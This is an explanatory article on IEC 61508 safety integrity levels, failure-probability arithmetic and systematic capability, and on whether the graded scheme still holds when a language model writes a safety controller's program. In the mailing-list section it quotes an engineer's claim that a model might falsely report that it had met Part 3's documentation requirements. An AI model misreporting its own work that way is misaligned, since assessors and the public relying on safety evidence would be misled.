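# Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 and AI-generated components: what graded assurance can and cannot express

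## Functional safety, IEC 61508 and AI-generated components

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 1998 and the second in 2010, and the final vote on a third closed in November 2026. Engineers apply the standard to emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, railway signalling, load indicators on cranes and the guards of factory machines. They assign each protective action a required grade from 1 to 4, called the safety integrity level (SIL), and the standard requires stricter design methods and more independent checking as the grade rises.

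IEC 61508 dates from a time when people did the design work. Learned models, especially the large language models that produce text and program code, can now do much of it. An AI-generated component is a component of conventional technology, such as a program, a piece of controller logic or a circuit, whose design such a model produced wholly or mainly. The finished component contains no AI. It is an open question whether a safety integrity level still means what it did when engineers did all the design work.

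### Equipment, hazards and safety functions

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. IEC (2004), in a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of an electric motor that can overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power in time provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input.

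The equipment under control is the machine, plant or vehicle that does the useful work. The second edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The equipment usually has a control system that makes it run as the operator wants. Protecting people is a separate job, although the same control system sometimes does both. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. The safety-related system is the hardware and software that carry out this function. A lawn-mower that switches itself off when it tips over, an example from IEC's brochure *Functional safety* (2015), has a safety function.

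The 2004 guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift for cleaning. A hazard analysis determines that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how reliably this must happen, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it and whether workers open the cover many times a day or less than once a month. In this example, the required level is SIL 2.

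That grade covers the whole chain of interlock switch, electrical circuit, contactors (heavy-duty relays), motor and brake. A component alone has no SIL. According to a note in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 for the third edition, engineers may apply the standard to part of a safety function, but doing so yields no final SIL statement for that part. So if a model writes the program between the switch and the brake, "SIL 2 code" is at best shorthand. Engineers can instead rate confidence that the program is free enough of design mistakes for use at that level, and the standard has a separate scale for this.

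### Wearing out and being wrong

A light bulb that burns out after a thousand evenings has suffered a random hardware failure, caused by physical degradation. Although nobody can predict exactly when a particular bulb will fail, engineers can estimate the failure rate from a large enough sample.

A heating timer that runs an hour late every spring because its designer forgot about summer time has a systematic failure, one that follows deterministically from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or operation. Every timer of that type goes wrong on the same night, and so will a new one bought to replace it. According to the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary entry for the drilling industry, an investigator can reproduce a systematic failure by recreating the conditions, and repair without a change to the design will usually not remove the cause.

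Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Failures caused by mistakes in a chip's logic are also systematic, although the silicon itself ages. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, gives human error in specification, design and programming as a typical cause of systematic failure, but a machine's mistakes belong in the same category. The definition requires a determinate cause that a change to the design or the process can remove, whoever or whatever made the mistake. A language model may write a different program each time someone asks, but once engineers freeze the program's text, a wrong line in it fails under the same conditions every time.

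IEC accepts, in both the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2025 draft, that the probability of systematic failure cannot in general be quantified. Both texts still allow a project to claim that a safety function achieves its numerical target, provided that the project has met all the requirements of the standard. Those requirements rest on "experience and judgement from practical experience gained in industry". For most of the standard's life, that experience has been with human mistakes and the checks that catch them. If an AI model errs in other ways, or if reviewers miss its errors more often, meeting the requirements gives less support to the claim that the target has been achieved.

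### The safety lifecycle and the people who check

Programmable systems are usually too complex for anyone to identify every way they can fail or test everything they can do. IEC 61508 therefore spreads the work of assurance over a safety lifecycle, an ordered set of phases from concept to disposal. Rausand's diagram of the early standard has sixteen phases, as does the 2025 draft. The early phases define the scope, analyse hazards and risks, write the overall safety requirements and allocate them to particular systems. Planning for operation, validation and installation comes next, followed by realisation, in which engineers design and build the hardware and software. The remaining phases cover installation, validation, operation, modification and disposal. A modification sends the project back to whichever earlier phase it affects. AI-generated components enter during realisation, after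 the requirements have been set, and a program that correctly implements a badly chosen requirement is still dangerous.

Four kinds of checking accompany these phases, and ordinary speech tends to run them together.

| Activity | What it establishes | Who usually does it | On the blade machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The output of one phase meets the requirements for that phase | The development organisation, often a colleague of the designer | A reviewer compares the interlock program with its design specification |
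| Validation | The finished system meets its safety requirements | The manufacturer or system integrator, sometimes with the operator | A tester lifts the cover by 5 mm and times the blade |
| Functional safety assessment | The project has achieved functional safety | People with a stated degree of independence from the project | An assessor examines the records and the machine and gives a judgement |
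| Certification | A product or process conforms to the standard | An outside certification body | The body issues a certificate to the manufacturer |

A program can match its specification, and so pass verification, but fail validation because the specification left out the inertia of a heavier blade, which still takes two seconds to stop. The standard also includes a functional safety audit, which checks whether the project followed its planned procedures. The foreword to each edition states that IEC itself does not attest conformity, so independent bodies sell certification. Gofore (2025), a consultancy, names the TÜVs, a family of German inspection companies, as typical third-party assessors.

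In each of these four activities, people produce evidence by reading, testing or judging. An AI-generated component can go through all four, since each examines a document, a program or a machine, but the reader can assume less about where the document came from. Someone reviewing a colleague's program can ask why a certain line is there and expect the colleague to explain their thinking.

### Seven parts, many offspring and a third edition

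IEC 61508 has seven parts. Part 1 contains the general requirements for management, documentation, the overall lifecycle and assessment. Part 2 covers the safety-related system and its hardware, and Part 3 covers its software. Part 4 defines terms. Part 5 gives example methods for determining a SIL, Part 6 gives guidance on applying Parts 2 and 3, and Part 7 describes the techniques and measures that Parts 2 and 3 refer to. An AI-generated program therefore falls mainly under Part 3 and an AI-generated circuit under Part 2, while Part 1 applies to the project as a whole.

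Parts 1 to 4 of IEC 61508 are a basic safety publication, so IEC's technical committees should build on them, where applicable, when they write standards for their own fields. IEC 61511 does this for the process industries, such as refineries and chemical plants. IEC 62061 does it for machinery, and IEC (2021) aligned the definitions in its current edition with Part 4 of IEC 61508. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, is less closely tied to IEC 61508, because car makers developed it after concluding that they could not adapt IEC 61508 to their domain. Sector standards use the vocabulary of their trade and can simplify requirements, but according to IEC's guide they usually leave the detailed design of subsystems to IEC 61508. A plant builder may therefore work to IEC 61511 without ever consulting IEC 61508. The supplier of the plant's safety controller works to IEC 61508 directly, and its programmers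 are the ones tempted to use a code-writing model.

The published edition of IEC 61508 is still Edition 2, from 2010. IEC circulated the draft of Edition 3 for vote on 14 February 2025 and closed that vote on 9 May. Voting on the final texts of Parts 1, 2 and 5 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's entries for those texts (2026). IEC had registered the final text of Part 3, on software, on 1 June. After the vote, the entry for Part 1 still listed the edition as in development, and no announcement of publication had appeared by early December 2026. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date.

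Readers should treat wording from the 2025 draft with some care. IEC stated on its cover that the text was subject to change and unsuitable for reference, and the text did change. The list of main changes in the 2026 entry includes more detailed requirements on people's competence, which the draft's list does not. Both lists include new requirements on the independence of those who check, and a clarification of how the standard's scope relates to artificial intelligence. The draft handles that relationship by sorting AI software into technology classes. IEC has also moved the material on semiconductors from Part 2 into a separate Part 2-1, which designers of generated circuits will need to consult.

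### Three places for AI

AI can be used in the blade machine in very different ways. For example, a camera and a neural network could replace the switch on the cover and decide, while the machine runs, whether a hand is near the blade. Part of the safety function is then a trained model, called a learned component, and the evidence has to cover how the model behaves on images that nobody has seen yet.

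Suppose instead that a learned controller sets the blade's speed to suit the material, while the cover, switch and brake stay the same. The AI is then part of the equipment that the conventional safety function guards. Its errors still matter to the risk assessment, because IEC counts the interaction between the equipment and its control system as a source of risk. A controller that often drives the blade too fast could require a stronger brake or a higher safety integrity level, but the interlock can work even if nobody understands the controller.

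AI can also write a machine's safety program without being part of the machine. An engineer gives a model the requirement about 5 mm and one second, the model writes the interlock program, and the engineer loads it into an ordinary controller. No model runs when a worker lifts the cover. This is the oddest case for the graded scheme, because the program being assessed is of a familiar kind and only the way it was written is new.

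The main examples are controller logic, embedded C and hardware descriptions. Controller logic runs on a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer found in most factories. Engineers often write it as a ladder diagram, a drawing of contacts and relays joined by lines. IEC classes ladder diagrams as a limited variability language, meaning that its capabilities suit its application and little else. Embedded C is a general-purpose language for small processors, such as the one inside a gas detector. It gives the programmer far more freedom, but it also permits mistakes that a ladder diagram hardly allows, such as writing to the wrong place in memory. A hardware description specifies a circuit as text, in a language such as VHDL or Verilog. A synthesis tool translates the text into a network of logic gates for a custom chip or for a field-programmable gate array, a standard chip that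 the user configures. Because of this translation, someone reviewing the text is one step further from the finished object than someone reviewing a ladder diagram.

### How far industry has gone

Public information from 2026 on AI in safety-related design describes more plans than finished products. *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), released on 28 October on the German science news service idw, describes AI4SDV, a European project with more than 50 partners from industry and research. The partners want an open set of tools in which AI helps to generate code and tests and to find errors in system architectures. In the long term they expect AI to support up to 80 percent of engineering tasks, and they aim to cut errors in the first complete versions of functions by more than 30 percent. These targets are not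 evidence that generated code is already used in the brakes of production cars, and "support" can mean anything from drafting a test to writing the whole program.

Jan Reich, who heads safety engineering at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, one of the partners, sees the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe) as the bottleneck. Reich thinks faster development gains little if the safety case arrives months later. The institute is therefore studying how engineers can review and correct AI-generated results, and how AI could help with safety analyses. Using AI for those analyses would mean that models help both to develop a system and to check its safety.

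In July 2025 a contributor to the System Safety mailing list, a forum for safety engineers, asked how the profession could protect the public given the "inexorable" replacement of procedural code by language models. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, replied that standards already govern safety-critical coding in most industries, including DO-178C for avionics, ISO 26262 for cars, and IEC 61508 for process plants and much else. He reported that nobody he knew working on Edition 3 of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep neural network inside a safety function to satisfy Part 3. His quick answer was that ordinary code "developed" by a language model could not satisfy it either. Part 3 has over 50 documentation requirements, and he argued that a model might hallucinate that it had fulfilled them all, but no human assessor would take the claim seriously. As far as he knew, none of these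 standards made any provision for such code.

Ladkin is surely right that the obligation still applies when a machine writes the code, and a company that pasted a model's output into a safety controller would have nothing to show an assessor. But his argument is strongest against a model working alone, and applies much less to the arrangement AI4SDV describes, where a model drafts the code and engineers specify, review, test and document it. A program that no person wrote can still have fifty accurate documents. Whether they justify as much confidence as they would for a program written by engineers depends on what the grade is meant to assure, and on how much of that assurance is a measured failure rate.

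## How a safety function gets its level and how failure is calculated

Engineers set the required level of a safety function before they design it. They start from a possible accident, decide how often they could tolerate it, and work out how much of the prevention must come from the new function. After choosing the sensors, controllers and valves, they calculate whether these are reliable enough. A chemical reactor with invented but realistic figures can illustrate both steps.

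### From the hazard to a target

At a chemical plant, two chemicals flow into a closed vessel and react, giving off heat. If the cooling fails, or an operator adds too much of one ingredient, the reaction speeds up and the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. Hazard analysis is the search for such sequences and their causes. The analysts expect the pressure to pass its safe limit 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. The vessel already has a relief valve, which is spring-loaded and opens under pressure to vent the contents. It fails to open 1 time in 100. With no further protection, the vessel would burst 0.2 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻³ times a year, or once in 500 years.

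Whether once in 500 years is acceptable is partly a social question. In the 2025 draft of Part 5, IEC lists the law, regulators' guidance, industry standards and agreements between the parties among the inputs, and counts the views of the people exposed to the danger as an important factor. In the university lecture *Systems of High Safety and Security*, Lüth (2025) gives example ceilings for one person's yearly risk of death: 10⁻⁴ for an employee, 10⁻⁵ for a member of the public, and 10⁻⁶ as a risk most people would regard as negligible. The employee's ceiling covers everything at work that might kill the most exposed person, so a single safety function can account for only part of it. Companies may set a stricter limit for an event that could kill many people at once, because they and the public are especially averse to such events. Suppose the reactor's owner settles on 10⁻⁵ bursts a year,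 or one in 100,000 years.

The step from 2 × 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁵ is the necessary risk reduction, a factor of 200. To achieve it, the owner installs a high-pressure shutdown. A sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares the reading with a limit, and a shutdown valve closes the feed pipe if the reading is too high. An AI model wrote the controller's program. The shutdown may fail on at most 1 demand in 200:

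PFDavg ≤ 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.2 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻³

PFDavg is the average probability that a rarely needed safety function fails dangerously when a demand arrives. A limit of 5 × 10⁻³ puts the shutdown in SIL 2.

Without the relief valve, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4, so the credit for one mechanical device lowers the requirement by two levels. The result is equally sensitive to the tolerable frequency. Lüth works through a chemical plant example that also has one demand in five years and a factor of 1 in 100, which in that case is the chance that the hazardous event kills someone. The tolerable frequency there is only 10⁻⁶ deaths a year, so the safety function needs SIL 3.

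### Layers of protection and risk graphs

The reactor calculation is a small layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method widely used in the process industries. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) describes how analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probability of each layer of protection, then compare the product with the tolerable frequency. The remaining gap is the target for the new safety function.

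The multiplication works only if the layers are independent of each other and of whatever started the problem. If the same sticky polymer can block the relief valve and jam the shutdown valve, engineers can't multiply failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 to get 1 in 20,000. When they cannot rule out such links, Jahanian recommends other methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of failures and can represent a shared cause.

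A risk graph assigns a SIL without using an explicit failure probability. The analysts judge how bad the consequences would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid the danger, and how likely the unwanted event is. Each answer selects a branch, and the last branch ends at a SIL. Because each answer covers a range, whoever calibrates the graph must set the limits of those ranges. One approach is to calibrate it so that a case at the worst end of every range still meets the risk target. IEC calls this very conservative, since few real cases are that bad in every respect.

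Part 5 illustrates several methods, including a severity matrix, but IEC does not prescribe any of them or specify which level a particular function needs. Two competent teams could therefore reach different levels for the same reactor without breaking the standard.

### The two scales

IEC 61508 has two scales for safety functions, depending on how often they have to act. Low demand mode covers functions needed no more than once a year, such as the reactor shutdown, which has to act once in five years. Its measure is PFDavg, the average probability of dangerous failure on demand. High demand or continuous mode covers functions needed more often, such as a car's brakes, which act many times in an hour. Its measure is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour.

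| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | Risk reduction factor (1 ÷ PFDavg) | High demand or continuous: PFH | Average time between dangerous failures at that PFH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
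| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

In both scales the lower limit of each band belongs to the band and the upper limit does not.

A broken reactor shutdown system can go unnoticed for months, so the risk depends on the chance that it is broken when the pressure rises. A broken brake meets a demand almost at once, so the risk depends on how often it fails. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a help page from the automation company Omron, includes an IEC answer with a formula for each case. The hazard rate is the demand rate times the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) in low demand mode, and the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) in high demand mode.

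The per-demand and hourly scales are easy to confuse, as Lüth's lecture does in its example of a hydraulic press. The press makes 50 strokes an hour, 1 hazardous event in 100 leads to serious injury, and the tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁸ an hour. The lecture divides the tolerable frequency by both the stroke rate and the chance of injury, gets 2 × 10⁻⁸, and reads SIL 3 from the hourly column. But that result is a probability per stroke. At 50 strokes an hour, it amounts to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

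The lowest failure targets on the scales are 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC applies these limits to any single safety-related system, even one with several channels, and says they represent what is currently achievable for relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics. Simple systems may do better. If the reactor needed risk reduction by a factor of more than 100,000, the owner would have to add a separate means of protection or make the process itself less dangerous.

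Each band spans a factor of ten, so the level alone is a rough requirement. A shutdown with a PFDavg of 9 × 10⁻³ falls within SIL 2, but the reactor would then burst 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, nearly twice the tolerable frequency. The owner therefore has to meet the PFDavg target of 5 × 10⁻³ as well as the level.

### Adding up hardware failures

Checking a design against the target mostly means counting hidden failures. If the shutdown valve closes by mistake, the plant loses production but nobody is in danger. If a wire to the sensor breaks, the controller can detect the missing signal and raise an alarm. But a valve that has rusted in the open position looks like a working one until the system tries to close it. Rausand classes this as a dangerous undetected failure. Operators look for such failures with a proof test, for example by closing the valve on purpose once a year.

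Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between proof tests. If the rate is constant and λT is small, the probability that a part has failed by time t after a test is about λt. This probability rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so it averages λT/2. A part that fails between tests stays broken for half the interval on average. The formula assumes that the test finds every hidden failure and that repair time is negligible.

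The shutdown needs all three of its parts, so engineers add their contributions. IEC considers this legitimate for hardware because engineers can estimate random failures with reasonable accuracy and combine them by the normal rules of probability. With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours:

| Part | Dangerous undetected failures per hour (λ) | Contribution to PFDavg (λT/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
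| Controller | 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Shutdown valve | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Whole shutdown | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |

The total is below the limit of 5 × 10⁻³. On these figures the vessel would burst about 7 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, which the owner can tolerate.

Although the average is lower, the probability of failure rises steadily during the year and reaches 7.1 × 10⁻³ just before each test. It is above 5 × 10⁻³ for the last three and a half months. IEC suggests that some companies may want to limit the peak too, for instance by requiring the probability to stay below the upper SIL boundary for 90 percent of the time. The reactor shutdown would meet this requirement, since its probability of failure never reaches 10⁻². Testing only every two years would double the average to 7.1 × 10⁻³, which is still in the SIL 2 band but above the target.

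The controller accounts for just over 1 percent of the total. If its hardware failed ten times as often, the total would rise only to 3.9 × 10⁻³. An engineer who wants to improve the result will therefore look at the valve, which accounts for three quarters of the total, and has no reason to look at the controller, which runs the AI-written program.

### A second valve

If the engineer adds a second shutdown valve to the same pipe, either valve can stop the feed, an arrangement called one out of two (1oo2). If the valves failed independently, the pair would contribute (λT)²/3, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The divisor is 3 rather than 4 because both valves go untested over the same period, so their chances of being broken rise together. The total for the whole shutdown function would be 9.3 × 10⁻⁴, just inside SIL 3.

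In practice, redundant valves share an air supply, a maintenance crew and the fluid in the pipe. A single cause, such as the wrong seal in both valves, can disable them both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. They date the first guideline on modelling these failures to 1975, in the nuclear industry.

Engineers often represent common causes with a beta factor, β, the fraction of one channel's dangerous failures that disable the other channel as well. With a β of 10 percent, the two valves together contribute:

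((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁴

About 97 percent of this comes from the common-cause term. The pair is still nearly ten times as good as a single valve, but the total for the shutdown is now 1.2 × 10⁻³, which is back in SIL 2. So reaching SIL 3 depended entirely on assuming that the valves fail independently.

The draft of Part 6 contains separate scoring tables for estimating β for logic subsystems and for sensors and final elements such as valves. IEC limits the method to hardware-related common causes, such as two valves seizing up in the same cold spell, so it does not cover two controllers with the same programming mistake.

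Besides a low enough total probability of failure, a design must meet Part 2's requirements for hardware fault tolerance, the number of hardware faults a system can suffer and still perform its safety function. A single valve has a fault tolerance of zero, and a 1oo2 pair has a fault tolerance of one. The requirements guard against overly optimistic failure data, since a second valve is useful even if the first is less reliable than its data sheet indicates. According to *Rationale*, a page from the chip maker Microchip, SIL 4 requires a fault tolerance greater than zero, so a single-channel design cannot qualify for that level however low its calculated probability of failure.

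### Does it matter who wrote the program?

The target of 5 × 10⁻³ came from the demand rate, the relief valve and the tolerable frequency. It would be the same if an engineer had written the controller's program by hand, because the required level depends on the hazard and not on who designed the component.

Demanding SIL 3 instead of SIL 2 because an AI wrote the program would tighten the failure target, but the owner could meet that target by testing the hardware every three months, which lowers the total to 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ without anyone examining the program. SIL 3 also brings stricter rules for design and checking, which would apply to the program. A company worried about AI-written code should ask for those rules directly, without claiming that the reactor has become more dangerous.

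The designer can still affect the calculation indirectly. Suppose the same AI model also wrote the program that runs the reactor day to day, and misunderstood the pressure sensor's units in both programs. The ordinary controller then lets the pressure climb too high, and the shutdown fails to respond for the same reason. The relief valve is unaffected because it works by a spring and has no software. Omron's text from IEC states that the demand rate times PFDavg gives the hazard rate only if the protection is adequately independent of the equipment and its control system. Otherwise, analysts have to include common causes, which raises the hazard rate.

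### A mistake that the sum leaves out

Now suppose the AI-written program contains a mistake. To suppress electrical noise, it ignores any pressure reading that differs sharply from the one before. It responds correctly to a slow rise in pressure but misses a very fast one. If 2 percent of the pressure rises at this plant are that fast, the program fails on 2 percent of demands. The program always responds the same way to the same readings, so the 2 percent measures how often the plant produces a rise fast enough to expose the mistake.

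The true PFDavg is then about 2 × 10⁻² + 3.5 × 10⁻³, or roughly 2.4 × 10⁻², which is in the SIL 1 band. Even if the relief valve copes with fast rises as well as slow ones, the vessel will burst 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, nearly five times the tolerable frequency. The calculated PFDavg is still 3.5 × 10⁻³, because the controller's line in the table covers only its chips and power supply, and there is no line for the program. An engineer could make the same mistake, which would affect the reactor in the same way and also leave the calculation unchanged.

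Better hardware barely helps, since the second shutdown valve reduces the true figure only to 2.1 × 10⁻², and a second controller running the same program would not reduce the 2 percent at all. Lüth writes the failure probability of two channels as the probability of a common-cause failure plus the product of their separate failure probabilities, and notes that systematic errors result in common-cause failures. If both controllers run the same program, its mistakes count entirely toward the common-cause term.

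IEC deliberately left design mistakes out of the sum because their probability cannot in general be quantified. The numerical values for each SIL apply to random hardware failures, according to the glossary of itemis, a software company. For systematic failures, IEC relies on measures that do not produce a number engineers could add to the table. The draft of Part 6 lists these as sound safety management, competent staff, the specified lifecycle activities and techniques, and an independent functional safety assessment.

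Lüth's lecture suggests another reason for leaving design mistakes out. Until recently, Lüth writes, developers could not leave a known bug in safety software and argue that the risk was small enough to neglect. Neural networks work correctly only with a certain probability, and standards for cars are already changing to accommodate them. Lüth fears that people will extend the same probabilistic argument to ordinary software with bugs that should be fixed. A line for programming mistakes in the reactor's table could encourage this, because a project with some margin left might use it to justify leaving a bug in. This is a good reason not to allow for known mistakes, but it does not apply to the noise filter in the reactor's program, which is dangerous because nobody knows about it.

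The hardware accounts for 3.5 × 10⁻³ of the permitted 5 × 10⁻³ probability of failure on demand, so unknown mistakes in the program may cause it to fail on no more than about 1 demand in 700. A program that fails on 1 demand in 50 far exceeds this limit, but with one demand every five years, the plant would run for an average of 250 years before the program failed. The owner therefore needs a reason other than the operating record to trust the program, whether a person or a model wrote it. The standard's separate scale for confidence in a part's design, called systematic capability, is meant to provide one.

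## How the standard grades protection against design mistakes

Systematic capability (SC) is a grade from 1 to 4 for an element (a part of a safety-related system, such as a sensor, a valve or a program). In the Edition 2 definition, given in *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014), the grade measures confidence that the element is free enough of systematic failure for a safety function of the matching SIL, as long as users apply it to the job its manufacturer specified and follow the safety manual. The reactor's shutdown is a SIL 2 function, so its AI-written program needs SC 2.

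Reeve, a safety consultant, shows a sample data sheet for a position sensor that lists an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of 9.4 × 10⁻³ and a systematic capability (SC) of 2. An engineer can recompute the PFDavg from the sensor's failure rate and test interval, but there is no formula for the SC. An assessor decides it by examining how the manufacturer developed the sensor, and Reeve warns that this takes some qualitative judgement.

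### What the recommendations oblige a developer to do

Developers usually earn the grade by choosing techniques from tables in the standard. Part 3 has a table for each stage of software work, from writing the requirements to modifying the finished program. The table below covers detailed design and coding. It comes from a December 1997 draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997). Later editions have changed some entries but kept the scheme.

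| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured methods (a set procedure for dividing up a design) | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Semi-formal methods (diagrams and tables with defined meanings) | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Formal methods (design in mathematical notation) | – | R | R | HR |
| Computer-aided design tools | R | R | HR | HR |
| Defensive programming (code that checks for abnormal values) | – | R | HR | HR |
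| Modular approach (small units with defined interfaces) | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Design and coding standards | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Structured programming (simple, orderly flow of control) | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Trusted or verified modules, if available | R | HR | HR | HR |

HR stands for highly recommended. A developer who leaves out an HR technique must explain why during safety planning and agree the explanation with the assessor. R, for recommended, is weaker advice, and a dash means that IEC makes no recommendation for or against the technique. Some tables also contain NR, for not recommended. A developer who uses an NR technique must justify it and get the assessor's agreement. In the 1997 draft, IEC rates fault correction by artificial intelligence as NR from SIL 2 upwards. That entry is about the architecture of the running software and does not apply to a model that writes the program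 beforehand.

Nothing in the table is therefore strictly compulsory or forbidden. A project needs only one of the three kinds of method at the top. Read literally, the table allows a team to use structured methods and no formal ones at SIL 4.

The tables in Part 2, which would apply to a generated circuit, are stricter. In Reeve's extracts, project management and documentation are mandatory at every level. IEC also grades how thoroughly developers must apply each technique. Low-effectiveness documentation consists of diagrams and descriptions in ordinary language, while high-effectiveness documentation adds company-wide rules on content, checklists and formal change control. According to Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, developers who choose a technique from the tables must apply it well enough to reach at least the stated effectiveness.

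Five of the nine recommendations in the table above become stronger between SIL 1 and SIL 2, two between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and one between SIL 3 and SIL 4, while the permitted probability of failure falls by a factor of ten at every step. Other tables change by different amounts. IEC does not offer a calculation that connects techniques to probabilities, because it considers that too many factors affect software for any algorithm to combine the techniques correctly in every application. It also reminds assessors that choosing techniques from the tables does not guarantee the required integrity.

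### Properties and rigour

A team can use a technique without benefiting from it, so Annex C of Part 3 links the techniques to properties that the work should have. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists sixteen of these properties, including completeness, correctness, freedom from faults, predictability and the ability to be safely modified. More than 200 requirements in the standard contribute to them, and the properties should emerge as the team follows the lifecycle, without developers building in each one separately. The post ends with the unanswered question of whether this will still be possible if AI generates the software.

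The meaning of a property such as completeness depends on the phase. A requirements specification is complete if it addresses every safety need that earlier phases allocated to the software. Module testing is complete if it covers every requirement in the design.

Annex C also has a scale of rigour for evidence. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), The 61508 Association's guide for assessors and developers, reproduces it. R1 evidence has few or no objective criteria for acceptance, as when a tester tries inputs that seem sensible. R2 evidence has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as the share of the code that tests have run. R3 evidence is systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as a formal proof. The annex suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4.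 Annex C is informative, so these suggestions are not binding.

The reactor's program needs only R1 evidence under this scheme. The software checklist in CASS (2024), a British scheme for assessing safety-related systems, also requires tests to run every statement in the program from SIL 2 upwards. A program with the dangerous noise filter could still pass. The tester feeds in a sudden pressure spike, expects the program to ignore it as noise, and sees that it does. The test has run every line of the filter and produced the expected result, but the expectation is wrong. The stricter SIL 3 requirement that tests follow every branch would not catch the mistake either.

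The filter is defensive programming, which IEC recommends at SIL 2. According to The 61508 Association, Annex C allows for this kind of conflict by treating the properties as goals that developers may have to trade against each other, such as simplicity against defensive design.

### Three routes to a grade

Route 1S is to develop an element under the full lifecycle, with suitable techniques and documents. Reeve lists two alternatives. Route 2S relies on a record of reliable service, which a newly generated program does not have. Route 3S is for existing software that has no such record and was not developed in compliance with the standard.

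For Route 3S, CASS asks for a full specification of what the software must do in its new application, as precise as for any other element of the same grade. The project also needs a design specification, documented reviews and tests of all parts of the code, and an analysis of the credible ways the software could fail. If the software contains functions the new application does not need, the project must show that they cannot interfere.

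Route 3S could tempt a company with AI-written code, since most of the evidence concerns the program as it stands. But a program that a model wrote last week for the current project is not existing software in any ordinary sense. If it were, any team could avoid Route 1S by writing the program first and then classing it as existing software. The route more naturally fits a communications library that a company generated for an earlier product and now wants to reuse. Still, Route 3S matters for AI-generated components in general, because it means IEC already accepts some documents written after the program.

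### Two elements, one level more

Designers can claim a higher grade for two elements together than either has alone. Two SC 2 elements, for example, may count as SC 3 if they are sufficiently independent. The limit is one level above the lowest grade in the combination, so an SC 1 element paired with an SC 2 element gives only SC 2, and adding a third SC 2 element to a pair of them still gives only SC 3. Microchip notes that designers may use an element in this way only once, so they cannot combine two of these SC 3 pairs to claim SC 4.

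The rule makes sense if a mistake in one element causes harm only if the other also fails. Reeve therefore requires a common-cause failure analysis, appropriate to the SIL, to justify treating the elements as independent. For hardware, Microchip suggests using different approaches and types of equipment, and avoiding shared power supplies or maintenance procedures.

Suppose the reactor's owner wants SC 3 and asks one AI model for two programs. They run on different makes of controller with separate power supplies and maintenance procedures. One program reads the pressure and the other reads the temperature. The hardware follows Microchip's suggestions, but both programs may discard sudden changes as noise. An assessor who looked only at the equipment would miss such a shared mistake and grant the extra level.

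### From good practice to a failure rate

Under IEC 61508, a project that has met all the requirements can claim the target for a safety function, including its software. This assumes that teams that followed the requirements for SIL 2, for example, have produced software that failed rarely enough for SIL 2. Only data could establish this, but IEC relies on experience and judgement instead.

*Software SILs*, an article in a newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, traces safety integrity levels to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which introduced a "level of safety integrity" because people thought that design faults, especially in software, could not be treated probabilistically. The level described how the whole safety function should behave and served as a label for a suitable set of development methods. IEC 61508 later extended it to include targets for the rate of dangerous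 failure.

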